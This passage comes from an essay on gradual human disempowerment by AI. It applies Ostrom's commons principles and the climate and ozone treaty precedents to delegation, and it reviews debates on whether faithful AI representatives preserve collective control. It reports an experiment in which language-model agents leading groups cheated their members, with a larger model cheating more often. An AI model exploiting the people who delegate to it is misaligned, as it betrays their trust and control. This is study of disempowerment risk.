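| 3. Most people affected by the rules can help change them | 74% | 27% |
| 4a. Monitors check the resource and its users | 76% | 14% |
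| 4b. Monitors are users or answer to them | 96% | 20% |
| 5. Penalties start small and rise with the offense | 65% | 25% |
| 6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 76% | 25% |
| 7. Governments don't challenge users' right to make rules | 68% | 30% |
| 8. Local groups are part of larger ones | 68% | 36% |

The best-supported principle is that monitors should answer to users, since 27 of the 28 communities with such monitors succeeded. Some other figures rest on very few cases, such as the five whose rules didn't fit local conditions. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. In a study of 95 Indian forests, those with guards were in worse condition, probably because villagers hire guards when a forest is already in trouble. The political scientists Singleton and Taylor argue that Ostrom's successful communities could follow the principles because their members were already vulnerable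 to one another.

*Explaining success and failure in the commons* (Baggio, Barnett and colleagues, 2016) re-examined 69 of the cases with a stricter definition of success, which ruled out conflict and distrust as well as damage to the resource. Successful communities averaged 8.7 of the 11 parts in the table, and unsuccessful ones averaged 4.3. Every community with 10 or 11 succeeded. No part was enough by itself, so adopting only the one or two that are politically easy probably wouldn't help much.

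### What delegation uses up

To apply the principles to AI, one first has to identify the shared resource. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats parts of AI itself as that resource, such as a collection of training data, a trained model or an allocation of computing power. But the members of a cooperative could share a model fairly and still hand every decision over to it.

For delegation, the best candidate for the shared resource is people's remaining ability to run things without AI, or to change how AI runs them. In the nurse's region, this includes the pool of trained schedulers, which shrinks each time a hospital stops training them. The users are all the people and institutions that delegate to AI, from the nurse to the health ministry. Unlike fishers, they can deliberately add to the resource by training people. But they may not notice it shrinking, because they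 need it only when something goes wrong.

*From Firms to Computation* (2025) gives an evolutionary reason to think Ostrom's principles could help. It describes them as changing what competition rewards, so that group members gain less by harming one another but can still experiment. The generous farms in Chassang's simulation lacked such incentives. However, the principles mainly restrain competition within a group. If all the hospitals in a region agreed to keep human schedulers, they might still lose patients to cheaper hospitals elsewhere.

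### How existing AI institutions measure up

Valencia's farmers know which fields have a right to water, and a region's hospitals could list who shares their pool of schedulers. No such list is possible for humanity, because almost anyone with an internet connection can delegate to an AI. Baggio and colleagues found that the first principle, clear membership, matters most when the resource moves, as tuna do. Firms can move work between countries in seconds, so the principle is both important and hard to meet.

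A total ban on delegation would repeat Dhulikhel's mistake, because some delegation, such as letting an AI book a holiday, does about as little harm as gathering twigs. The EU's AI Act fits local conditions better because it puts stricter duties on riskier uses. Governments have done less to match benefits to contributions. Britain charges large employers 0.5 percent of their pay bill to fund training, but a hospital that replaced its schedulers with AI would have a smaller pay bill and so pay less. Under a levy on delegated decisions, the hospital would pay more.

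The third principle, that people affected by rules can help change them, is mostly unmet. Nurses had no part in the White House accord, for example. The AI Act at least went through an elected parliament. Giving everyone a veto would make rules slower to adapt, though. Ostrom reports that when labor became more expensive, Swiss villages that needed unanimity to change their rules adapted more slowly than others.

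Outside evaluators now examine some companies' models, but delegation also needs monitors who examine the organizations that use AI. These monitors could count the decisions a hospital makes without human review and have it draw up a week's rosters by hand once a year. They would also have to answer to the people who depend on the hospital. METR is fairly independent because Anthropic can't veto what it publishes. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to publish is more like the guards at Dhulikhel.

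In some of the Japanese mountain villages that Ostrom describes, patrols on horseback looked for people harvesting before the official opening day. For an occasional offense, a patrolman might demand some cash and sake. The village could also confiscate the harvest and charge a fine for the return of tools and horses, and in the worst cases it banished people. One patrolman caught 30 villagers cutting poles early. They thought the headman had set the opening day too late to save their vegetables, and their fine was a donation to the village school.

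A hospital that failed its yearly test could similarly get a warning, then a higher levy, and finally lose permission to delegate its rosters. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes a series of penalties for AI agents themselves, including limits on how fast an agent can act and quarantine. Some agents keep no memory between sessions, so a penalty can contain them, but deterrence requires penalizing the people who operate them. European regulators can vary their fines, but the White House accord carries no penalties.

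AI governance has nothing like the Thursday court. If the nurse thought her hospital had broken an agreement about rosters, she would probably have to sue, and by the time she won there might be no schedulers left to reinstate. Slow or missing courts can also let a dispute escalate. Cox and colleagues recount that fishing communities at Chilika Lake in India had no effective way to settle a conflict with newcomers, and that violence in 1999 led to the shooting of four people.

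Under the seventh principle, AI companies could make their own rules as the irrigators did, but antitrust law may make them hesitate to agree on a slower pace. A government could help by saying in advance which safety agreements it will allow.

For the last principle, *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) proposes that developers should test their models, organizations that deploy AI should monitor it locally, regulators should set standards and liability, and the public should provide criticism and democratic pressure. Many countries have some version of these layers, but there is no strong global layer above them. Ostrom notes that overgrazing was rare in the Swiss Alps, and that where it did occur, one cause was several villages sharing a pasture without common rules. Like those villages, the leading AI powers largely lack common rules.

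### Many centers instead of one

Ostrom favored *polycentric* governance, in which many bodies of different sizes make decisions with some independence from one another. She didn't think villages could solve global problems by themselves, but she also doubted that a single authority could. *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009), her Nobel lecture, drew partly on her studies of American police. Small and medium-sized departments often did better than large ones at patrolling neighborhoods, while a crime laboratory could usefully serve a whole metropolitan area.

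In a 2010 paper on climate change, she argued that a policy adopted only at the global level was unlikely to win enough trust to work. Cities, regions and nations could start without waiting for a treaty and learn from one another's results. She acknowledged that some would free-ride and that polluting activities could move to places with weaker rules. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) suggests a similar division for AI, in which countries would coordinate to prevent catastrophic concentrations of power but try different approaches to many other issues.

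Variety would also provide some protection against delegating too much. If one region's hospitals could no longer manage without AI, they could hire human schedulers from a region that had kept them, which wouldn't be possible if every region had followed the same policy.

Having many centers doesn't guarantee that they treat people well. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) models people who can save money by joining a group and handing their decisions to its leader, who may cheat them. A cheated member can leave only after every fifth round.

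In the main example, a leader can expect to gain about 2.0 units by cheating one member until that member can leave. If the member leaves for good, the others have to share the group's fixed costs among fewer people. The leader would then lose about 2.3 units over the rest of the game in a group of seven, but only about 1.7 in a group of eight, so cheating is worthwhile only in the larger group. Thirty people would therefore need at least five groups to delegate safely. Groups smaller than three save too little to be worth joining.

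The researchers then ran ten simulations, each with 30 agents using OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna model. Several groups of suitable size coexisted at some point in every run, but groups repeatedly grew too large, cheated their members, lost them and formed again. When the agents started out independent, leaders took 92 percent of the gains from cooperation. When they started in one large group, leaders took 104 percent, which left the other members worse off than if they had all stayed independent.

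Every cheated member left at the next opportunity, but leaders could often replace them. A larger model, GPT-6 Sol, began cheating in 42 percent of the same situations, compared with 32 percent for Luna, and its explanations more often included the expectation that new members would soon arrive. Competition among organizations may therefore give people little protection if the organizations can soon replace anyone who leaves.

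### Where the comparison is weak

The irrigators Ostrom studied lived near each other, depended on the same water and could often see who was taking too much. They also had plenty of time to correct mistakes. The youngest institutions in her chapter on long-lasting cases were more than 100 years old. In a 1999 article in *Science*, she and four colleagues listed reasons why global commons would be harder to govern, including the number of users, the increasing speed of change and having only one globe to experiment on. Villagers who allow too many cows on a pasture can usually allow fewer the next summer, but a society that has lost everyone able to run a hospital without AI would need longer to train replacements.

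Some users can also walk away. A farmer who left Valencia's system would lose his water, but an AI company can move abroad, and a rich owner may expect to live well even if most people lose their influence. Cox and colleagues cite evidence that communities manage a resource less well when they depend on it less, and that links to outside markets can weaken cooperation. The people whom it is most important to restrain may therefore have the least need for an agreement on delegation.

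The comparison with Ostrom's communities fits some parts of the problem better than others. Leading AI companies are also few and deal with each other repeatedly, but one company's mistake might be irreversible. Everyday delegation leaves more room for mistakes but involves billions of people. Much of it is still local, though. For example, keeping enough schedulers in one region may involve only a dozen hospitals whose directors know each other.

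Larger groups can also govern themselves. Valencia's canals, for example, serve thousands of small farms. Cox and colleagues think sharing costs fairly and settling disputes cheaply could plausibly help at larger scales, but they didn't test this.

### Would cheap monitoring help?

AI could help Ostrom's results apply to larger groups by making it easier for people to see what others are doing. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite experiments with members of Chilean fisheries, who often formed a single group that included everyone when monitoring was cheap. Without monitoring, they formed more groups, and the groups were much smaller. Communication also helps. Ostrom reports that in laboratory games, anonymous people who can't talk take too much from a shared resource, but take less once they can discuss it. Personal AIs could give millions of people some of the information and contact that villagers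 get by living near each other.

Better information helps less if people can't act on it. The formula in *The Delegation Dilemma* implies that if a cheated member has a 50 percent chance of noticing and leaving, leaders have reason to be honest only in groups of up to five. Raising the chance to 100 percent increases the limit to seven. If members can also leave after every round instead of every fifth, the limit increases to 16. For the hospitals, this suggests that inspections would help much more if somebody also kept enough schedulers in training to make switching back practical.

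Timing may matter as much as monitoring. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, letting AI agents write their own fishing rules made the whole group 22.5 percentage points more likely to survive when fish were plentiful, but gave no advantage when the fishery couldn't feed everyone. Hospitals would similarly find it easier to agree on how many schedulers to train while they still had schedulers to spare.

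## Climate change as a precedent

A dozen hospitals might well agree on how many schedulers to train. It is harder to say whether all of humanity can change course together, but it has been trying to do so on climate change for more than thirty years. Power stations and cars do what their owners want, so nobody had to worry that these machines might pursue aims of their own. Governments also had expert advice from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has reported to them since 1990.

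Countries agreed that climate change was a danger. In 1992 they adopted a United Nations convention to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system". In Paris in 2015 they agreed to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Yet their combined emissions have not been consistent with these goals.

### Emissions, pledges and policies

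In 1992 the world emitted roughly 22.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2) from fossil fuels and cement. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* projects 38.2 billion tonnes for 2026, about 70 percent more. That would be 0.4 percent less than in 2025, but the estimate ranges from a 1.5 percent fall to a 0.6 percent rise, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026). The dip is mainly because the Iran conflict and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz reduced oil use. Emissions from deforestation and other changes in land use bring the 2026 total to a record 43.3 billion tonnes.

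Every year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares what countries have pledged with what their goals require. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints the summary of the October 2026 edition, which gives these cuts in greenhouse gases relative to 2025:

| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| If countries carry out their new pledges in full | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| To keep warming below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
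| To pass 1.5°C by as little as possible and return to it by 2100 | 18% | 45% |

UNEP no longer considers it possible to limit warming to 1.5°C, or to exceed that limit by less than 0.1°C. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their yearly emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

Current policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, countries' pledges to 2.6°C, and the pledges plus longer-term net-zero targets to about 2.1°C, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). The difference between pledges and policies has shrunk since UNEP's previous report, mostly because the United States left the Paris Agreement and UNEP stopped counting its pledge.

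### One country's share of the benefit

Suppose the world consists of 50 identical countries. Each emits a billion tonnes of CO2 a year, and each tonne does $200 of damage, which all 50 share equally. A country bears only $4 of the damage from each tonne it emits. Deeper cuts cost more. The first percent costs up to $4 a tonne, the second up to $8, and the fiftieth up to $200. A country that considers only itself will stop after 1 percent, although the countries together would do best if each cut its emissions by half.

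| | Benefit to one country | Its costs | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 cut by half | $100 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| It cuts 1%, the others cut by half | $98 billion | $0.02 billion | $98 billion |
| All 50 cut 1% | $2 billion | $0.02 billion | $2 billion |
| It cuts by half, the others cut 1% | $4 billion | $50 billion | −$46 billion |

This is the tragedy of the commons again, with governments in place of herdsmen. Governments can sign treaties, but there is no world government to make them stay. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett studied which treaties would survive without one. He called a treaty self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

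Suppose a treaty's members each make whatever cut is best for the members as a group. With four members, the best cut is 4 percent each. If one leaves, the other three reduce their cuts to 3 percent. The country that leaves saves $300 million in costs and suffers $240 million in extra damage, so it gains by leaving. With three members, the saving and the extra damage are both $160 million, so no member gains by leaving. The largest stable treaty therefore has three of the 50 countries as members. It raises the world's total cut from 0.5 billion tonnes to 0.56 billion, while the best total would be 25 billion.

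Barrett found that many countries can sustain such a treaty only when full cooperation would achieve little more than they would achieve separately. A treaty can also attract members by requiring little of them. Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement, under which each government writes its own pledge and faces no penalty for missing it. The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026) notes that the countries on course to meet their pledges have typically set targets much weaker than current trends would deliver anyway. The earlier Kyoto Protocol gave rich countries binding targets. The United States never ratified it, and Canada, on course to miss its target, announced in 2011 that it was leaving.

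William Nordhaus, another economist, proposed a remedy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Club members would adopt a minimum carbon price and put a tariff on all imports from non-members. In the example, a country gains $48 billion by staying out while the others cut emissions by half, so it would join if the tariffs cost it more than that. In Nordhaus's model, the only coalitions that were stable without penalties barely cut emissions. Small tariffs led to large coalitions that made deep cuts, although very high carbon prices were harder to sustain. Since January 2026, the European Union has charged for the emissions from producing imports such as steel and cement. This resembles his proposal, but the charge depends on how a product was made, not on whether its country belongs to a club.

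But free-riding may not be the main obstacle. The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020) that there is little evidence that governments base their climate policies on what other countries do. They blame conflict within countries between those who would gain from climate policy and those who would lose, such as coal companies and their workers. If they are right, a better treaty would help less than Nordhaus's model implies, because coal companies would fight it at home.

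### The Montreal Protocol

Governments did much better with CFCs, which once cooled refrigerators and propelled hairspray. One reason is that a large country could gain by acting alone. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that complying with the Montreal Protocol would cost the country about $21 billion. It put the benefits to Americans, mainly from fewer deaths from skin cancer, at about $3.6 trillion if other countries complied too and about $1.4 trillion even if none did. By contrast, a country in the climate example loses $46 billion if it cuts its emissions by half and the others don't follow.

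CFCs were also easier to replace than fossil fuels. A few chemical companies made most of them, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes. Coal, oil and gas supplied most of the world's energy in 1992 and still do.

The protocol also penalized countries for staying out. Members could not trade CFCs with non-members, so an outsider lost suppliers and customers each time another country joined. Once enough countries were in, joining was the better choice for the rest, which made the problem more like a coordination game than a commons. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 richer members set up a fund to help them with the costs.

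Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, and the parties have phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals it covers. In a 2022 assessment, scientists projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by around 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over the Antarctic. There was some cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and they later used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell. Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so the parties agreed in 2016 to phase those down as well.

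Humanity can therefore control an outcome that depends on nearly every country. But the protocol's negotiators could offer most governments and the largest producers a reason to take part, which has been much harder to do for fossil fuels.

### What people wanted from fossil fuels

The climate record may not show a failure of control. People wanted heating, transport and growing incomes, and fossil fuels provided them. *Climate Change and Longtermism* notes that almost all climate-economy models project higher average living standards than today's, even with plausible amounts of warming. Income per person may rise by several hundred percent by 2100, although the harm from warming will fall disproportionately on poorer people. On this view, emissions reflect what governments actually preferred, and governments overstated how much they were willing to pay for a cooler planet.

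This could be partly true, but we can't establish it from the emissions. In the example with 50 countries, every government cuts by 1 percent even though all of them would prefer that everyone cut by half. We can't infer what a country would choose for all of them from what it does when it can't affect the others. Some people also had almost no say, such as the inhabitants of low-lying islands and everyone not yet born.

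Another defense is that humanity does have control but has exercised it slowly. Total CO2 emissions grew by 0.3 percent a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7 percent in the decade before. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026) counts 40 economies that significantly reduced their fossil emissions between 2016 and 2025 while growing, up from 22 in the previous decade. Electricity from new solar plants became about 90 percent cheaper between 2010 and 2023. The growth of solar, wind and electric vehicles now offsets about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise add.

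Projections of warming have come down too. UNEP projected between 3 and 3.5°C when governments signed the Paris Agreement. It has credited the agreement with a "pivotal" role in the decline, according to Carbon Brief's *New country climate plans ‘barely move needle’ on expected warming*. Not all of the decline is real progress, though. The projection for current policies dropped from 3.1 to 2.8°C in a single year, but UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) attributes part of that drop to changes in method. The 2026 outlook is worse than the previous one because of the US withdrawal and upward revisions to past emissions, as a co-author of the report explains in Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*.

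It is also hard to tell how much of the progress people controlled. Fossil emissions fell by 5.7 percent during the pandemic in 2020 and then rose again, and a war caused much of the 2026 dip. Cheap solar power was less of an accident, since several governments paid for early panels partly out of concern for the climate. But they also wanted new industries. China accounts for half of the emissions that renewables and electric vehicles now avoid, and it would have wanted those industries even without a climate treaty.

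People failed the reversal test for 1.5°C because they acted too slowly. UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, said in the National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030*, "We procrastinated, and now we are saying this window has closed." People can still pass the test for 2°C. When a problem gets worse gradually, a slow response may still avoid the worst outcomes, but not all the bad ones.

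### Was good advice enough?

Writers on gradual disempowerment have argued about the climate precedent since Kulveit and colleagues published their paper. In an online discussion of the paper, one critic expected politicians to stay aware of what AIs were doing and to change any system with obviously bad consequences. Another participant replied that politicians already had something like an oracle in the IPCC's reports, but the reports hadn't made them act on the scale required. An AI that truthfully told leaders to coordinate might therefore have little effect. The critic answered that the IPCC was much less gloomy about the world's present course than this implied, and asked how the world had become so prosperous if coordination was so hard.

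A third participant in the discussion was torn. If people learn from their AIs that something bad is coming, they will ask what they can do about it, and the AIs might suggest new ways to coordinate. But some people would rather not cause trouble or question a cherished belief. An AI that respects this is doing what its owner wants, even if she ends up worse off. He called the pessimistic view a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", meaning that an AI that serves people's preferences can't supply wisdom they lack.

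The IPCC does less than a personal AI representative could. It describes what different policies would lead to, but its mandate doesn't let it recommend one, and it doesn't negotiate for anyone. The precedent is therefore evidence against the idea that faithful machines and accurate warnings are enough, but it is weaker evidence about AIs that can also make deals.

Still, governments already had professional negotiators, and have sent them to a climate summit nearly every year since 1995. Fewer than 200 governments are involved, so they are far easier to assemble than eight billion people. The countries in Barrett's model know all the costs and benefits and can negotiate without difficulty, yet only three of them join the treaty. AIs that only made negotiation easier wouldn't change that, but AIs that could verify each country's cuts and impose penalties automatically might, if governments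 first agreed to let them.

### How delegation differs from emissions

| | CFCs | Greenhouse gases | Delegation to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main actors | A few chemical companies | China, the US, India and the EU emit 59% of fossil CO2 | A few companies build the leading models, but billions of people may delegate |
| Alternatives | Affordable within years | Cheap for electricity, less so for steel or flying | Human work, at a growing disadvantage |
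| Evidence of damage | Measurements of ozone | Measurements of CO2 and temperature | No agreed measure |
| Time to recover | Decades | Centuries or more without large-scale CO2 removal | Unknown |

The effects of delay are easier to predict for the climate than for AI. Five more years of CO2 emissions at the current level would raise peak warming by about 0.1°C, according to UNEP. Nobody can give a similar figure for five more years of delegation to AI, which is changing quickly; ChatGPT didn't exist five years ago. Treaties that take a decade to negotiate and another to come into effect may be too slow for AI, even if they would be adequate for emissions.

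The climate may be harder to restore than human scheduling, though. To return to 1.5°C by 2100, people would have to remove about 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air, and new removal technologies currently offset less than half an hour's worth of fossil emissions each year. Even a return to 1.5°C would not bring back "the same world we left", a phrase quoted in Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares*. A region that regretted its AI rosters could train new schedulers within a few years, if someone still knew how to teach them.

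But reversing a decision depends on politics as well as skills. Climate change leaves people's votes and wages largely intact, so they can still use both to demand a change. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken these means of control. Climate change is a partial precedent for this too, since companies that profited from fossil fuels spent some of the money opposing limits on their use.

Harm from delegation would also be harder to see. Anyone can look up the concentration of CO2, which is forecast to average 427.7 parts per million in 2026, and measurements of the air exposed the factories that were still releasing CFCs. No instrument measures how much influence people have lost over their hospitals. Faithful AIs might fill part of this gap by giving their owners honest estimates, but someone would first have to work out what to measure.

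The small number of actors gives more reason for hope, at least about the development of new models. Only a few companies build the most capable ones, and they depend on advanced chips that even fewer companies can make. Governments could therefore try something like the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, blocking sales of these chips to countries that stay out of an agreement. This would have little effect on the use of existing models, such as by a hospital whose current model is already good enough to draw up its rosters.

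## Whether collective control needs mechanisms of its own

A trade ban on AI chips would work only if governments agreed on it and enforced it. People with faithful AIs might reach such agreements naturally, or they might need institutions that no personal AI can provide. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, has argued about this online with some of the people who wrote the gradual disempowerment paper.

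### Greenblatt's case for faithful advisers

Greenblatt expects people to ask their AIs what would happen under different ways of running a company or a government. If the honest answer is that people would end up powerless, they will choose something else. Shareholders, for example, will vote against a plan that would leave them poor or dead. He expects people to keep explicit control of organizations and to want the AIs that run them to be honest, at least with whoever is in charge. If a few organizations went astray anyway, everyone else could stop them through the courts.

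Greenblatt concedes that problems requiring coordination might not work this way. A warning can stop an investor from signing away her own vote, but it doesn't help the 100 firms in the delegation game. He thinks this exception is less important than his critics believe, because people who each look after their own power will mostly keep it.

One critic asked Greenblatt to imagine two teams of people and AIs. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B gives the same instruction but adds that its people must stay in charge. The critic predicted that A would win and that its people would no longer be in power. Greenblatt answered with a version of the strategy-stealing argument, in which B's AI can do whatever A's does and let its people decide later how to use what it wins. B's AI must also keep them alive, he said, but feeding everyone on Earth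 costs only about 1 percent of world GDP. Another participant replied that keeping people as comfortable as they are today would take nearly all of today's GDP. That share would fall to 1 percent if the economy grew a hundredfold, but until then B would have to spend far more of its resources on its people than A would.

Greenblatt's main claim is that *some* people would keep power. He thinks extreme concentration of power is plausible and says his argument shouldn't reassure a typical person. So he could be right about the shareholders even if the nurse lost nearly everything. But he also believes that representatives who helped people use the power they have now would mostly solve the problem, and the nurse has some.

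One of the paper's authors replied that even leaders control less than Greenblatt assumes. Chief executives and prime ministers get money and status from their institutions and largely serve those institutions in return, often without noticing. He imagined an AI that tells its owner she is losing her influence and that only a massive reform of government would help. The AI then says it would be illegal to advise her on how to bring about that reform, and offers mental health advice instead. The state could forbid even a fully faithful AI from helping her.

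Another critic asked what a representative could do for a worker whose labor nobody needs, since she has nothing to bargain with. The problem is worse because she may lose her job before AIs stop depending on the skill of their users, and until then large organizations will use them better than she does.

### Duvenaud's diplomats and monkeys

David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to lead a team at Anthropic. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in August 2025, he argued that solving alignment might not be enough. He was less certain in the online discussion, where he wrote that fully aligned representatives won't necessarily solve important collective action problems in people's favor, but that what matters is whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together.

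His first example is a group of small states in an arms race, each of which gets a very capable AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate a treaty that no human could have devised. They might also race to be the first to commit to a threat. If some diplomats are less capable than others, they may refuse to sign a complicated power-sharing deal in case their states eventually lose their power under it. A simple treaty that every diplomat understood might then do better than a cleverer one.

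In his second example, monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a city where humans make all the important decisions. Some of the monkeys have human advocates who sincerely work for them. Other humans, along with companies and government offices, pursue only their own growth and security. The advocates can see what is happening, but they earn less than people who don't spend their time on monkeys, and they gradually become a small, weak constituency. Developers bid for the land and the government taxes it. Eventually even monkeys with index funds have to sell, and then rent bankrupts them.

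The monkeys lose because many humans in the city don't work for any monkey. If every AI has a principal, those humans correspond to AIs that work for companies and governments, so the comparison fits only if ordinary people don't really control these organizations. The monkeys also can't vote on the city's taxes. If they could, and their advocates could get them to vote together, they could exempt the forest from them.

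Another commenter compared perfect alignment to every human becoming a smarter and faster thinker. People would get better at finding ways to coordinate, but also at subverting them for their own benefit. The commenter thought coordination would probably win this race, without being sure. One way to see what the race depends on is to suppose that an agreement holds if

p × F > g

where g is what a party gains by cheating, p is the chance that the others catch it and F is the penalty. With p = 0.5, F = 6 and g = 2, the agreement holds, because 3 is more than 2. Suppose smarter AIs find cheats worth 4. If they also find ways to hide them, so that p falls to 0.25, the agreement fails. If inspectors improve faster and p rises to 0.9, it survives, with 5.4 against 4. Intelligence can push p and g in either direction. F also depends on whether anybody has the power to punish a cheat, and a state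 that nobody can punish will ignore even a perfect inspector.

The experiments on groups of AI agents don't answer Duvenaud's question, since agents that reasoned more cooperated less in some games and more in others.

### Who gains most from better coordination

In *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* (June 2025), Jan Kulveit supposes that individuals hold 60 percent of the world's agency and corporations and states hold 20 percent each, and then gives all of them AIs.

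Someone who sues a large company today faces better lawyers, but they are human and she may outwit them. If both sides rely on AI, she will have a cheap model and the company will have an expensive one that it can run for as long as it likes. Kulveit expects her model to lose, though he says there is no proper theory of how such differences affect bargaining.

He also thinks that equal models wouldn't be enough. A corporation has always had to divide its thinking among many employees, who lose information and wait for each other's decisions. AI can remove this handicap, which a single person never had. The company's AIs can share everything and follow one plan, but the AIs of a thousand customers serve owners who want different things. He therefore thinks that representatives would help somewhat, but that people also need something like a state that is itself aligned with empowering its citizens.

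A commenter on the post answered that individuals' AIs could coordinate much better than human negotiators do, so companies wouldn't have all the advantage. This assumes that the AIs share values, which is more likely for the AIs of patients who all want a safer ward than for those of a whole city. Another commenter asked why companies would act in ways that are catastrophic for their own shareholders. The delegation game is one possible explanation. Another is that the shareholders do very well and the catastrophe falls on people who own no shares.

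A third commenter had proposed a system of representatives that avoids some of Kulveit's objections. The government would assign each citizen an equally powerful AI, which the citizen could adjust to their own values. The AIs would then debate under fixed rules, like a legislature with one member for each citizen. The government would have to ban privately run AIs to stop the rich from buying stronger ones. Citizens might well have collective control in this system, but much of it would come from the legislature and the ban.

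### Handing over decisions to gain control

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, disputes that people lose control when they stop making decisions. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he describes humans as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and compares keeping them in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. He argues that an aligned AI could increase people's effective control by handling complex problems better than they can.

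This fits the definition of control as reliably achieving the goals one sets. Suppose a health ministry that plans flu vaccinations by hand meets its target in six winters out of ten, and one that leaves the planning to AI meets it in nine. The second ministry has more control, although its officials decide less, as long as it can change the target. People might still object on grounds that Bales (2024), as described by Chin and colleagues, separates into *domination*, in which AI systems exercise power over people, *incapacitation*, in which they undermine people's power to get what they want, and *disenfranchisement*, in which they play the key role in determining humanity's future. Davidson's handover needn't involve domination or incapacitation, but it could still disenfranchise people if they had no way to take the decisions back.

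Davidson guesses that a future in which alignment is solved but *everyone* is still disempowered is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also suggests leaving much of the problem for later, because it would develop slowly and people could study it as it happened and use better AI to respond. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) gives another reason for doubt, which is that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while hospitals still needed nurses, the nurses would keep some of their influence.

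Waiting for trouble before acting is safe only if people can still act once they notice it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how they might lose that ability. Institutions come to see human deliberation as an expensive bottleneck, so they delegate more. People then get out of practice, until they can no longer challenge the decisions or undo the delegation. Each step is plausible but not inevitable. For example, a hospital that delegated scheduling to AI but kept training human schedulers would still have people able to challenge the schedules and take the work back.

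### Two worlds with the same AIs

Comparing two imaginary worlds can test whether collective control is separate from individual control. Both worlds have the same ten countries, with the same people, wealth and weapons, and every AI does what its principal wants. The countries must decide whether AI may launch missiles without a human order. A country that allows this can react faster than its rivals, so each gains by allowing it, whatever the others do.

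The first world has a treaty under which ministers vote every year on what AI may do and inspectors check that countries comply. A country that breaks the rules loses more in trade than it gained. The second world has no such treaty and no substitute for it.

| What all ten countries want | World with the treaty | World without it |
|---|---|---|
| No launches by AI | No launches by AI | AI may launch |
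| AI may launch only at incoming missiles | AI may launch only at incoming missiles | AI may launch |
| No limits | AI may launch | AI may launch |

Individual control is the same in both worlds, since no AI disobeys anyone. Joint power is the same too, because the ten countries could all hold back in either world. But in the second world the result never changes, whatever the countries want, so they get their wish in the last row only by luck. The countries therefore have collective control of this outcome only in the first world. Since individual control is the same in both worlds, it doesn't guarantee collective control.

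Collective control depends on individuals, but it doesn't follow from each of them controlling their own AI. Even a treaty works through individuals, such as ministers who vote, inspectors who travel and customs officers who stop ships. But collective control also depends on what individuals have promised, what they expect of each other and who has authority to act for them. Similarly, the meaning of a sentence depends on the order of its words as well as the words themselves, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" mean different things. We can't infer these promises, expectations and authority from the fact that everyone's AI is faithful.

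A better objection is that the second world couldn't last. All ten countries would prefer the treaty, so they would have their AIs draft one, and the second world would turn into the first. Greenblatt's optimism and Krier's hopes for bargaining both suggest this. But this is a prediction about how people would get a mechanism, and it assumes that they need one. In effect, Greenblatt and Duvenaud disagree about whether faithful AIs would build the mechanisms in time. Comparing the two worlds can't settle that disagreement, because it doesn't show how often the real world would resemble the second one.

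A custom, a price or a set of linked contracts could also serve as the mechanism, without a world government, if it reliably carried out what people decided and let them change their minds. In the example, the treaty left the AIs faithful and discouraged cheating. Countries could instead build AIs that refused to launch missiles even when a general ordered it. That might be harder to cheat on, but the general would have less individual control, so people may sometimes have to give up a little individual control to get more collective control.

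### Whether there was any control to lose

Some critics of the gradual disempowerment argument say that humanity has never controlled its future, so faithful AIs can't take that control away. They argue that companies already ignore laws and a few people already hold most of the power, and that AI has had little to do with either.

The critics are right that "losing control of the future" suggests more control than people have ever had, but people do control some outcomes. They saved the ozone layer, and in many countries they can vote out a government, so they have something to lose. They also have other influence that makes collective control easier to get. If nurses strike today, hospital managers have to listen. If machines did their work, nurses could still have the legal right to strike but achieve nothing by using it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the general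 possibility that formal authority persists after effective influence has gone.

The same work distinguishes having little influence from being permanently disempowered. People are permanently disempowered only if they also have no realistic way to regain influence. Even if humanity has little influence today, it can still build new institutions, and it would be worse off if it lost that ability. People can also have good reason to want control they have never had, as they did with smallpox before they eradicated it.

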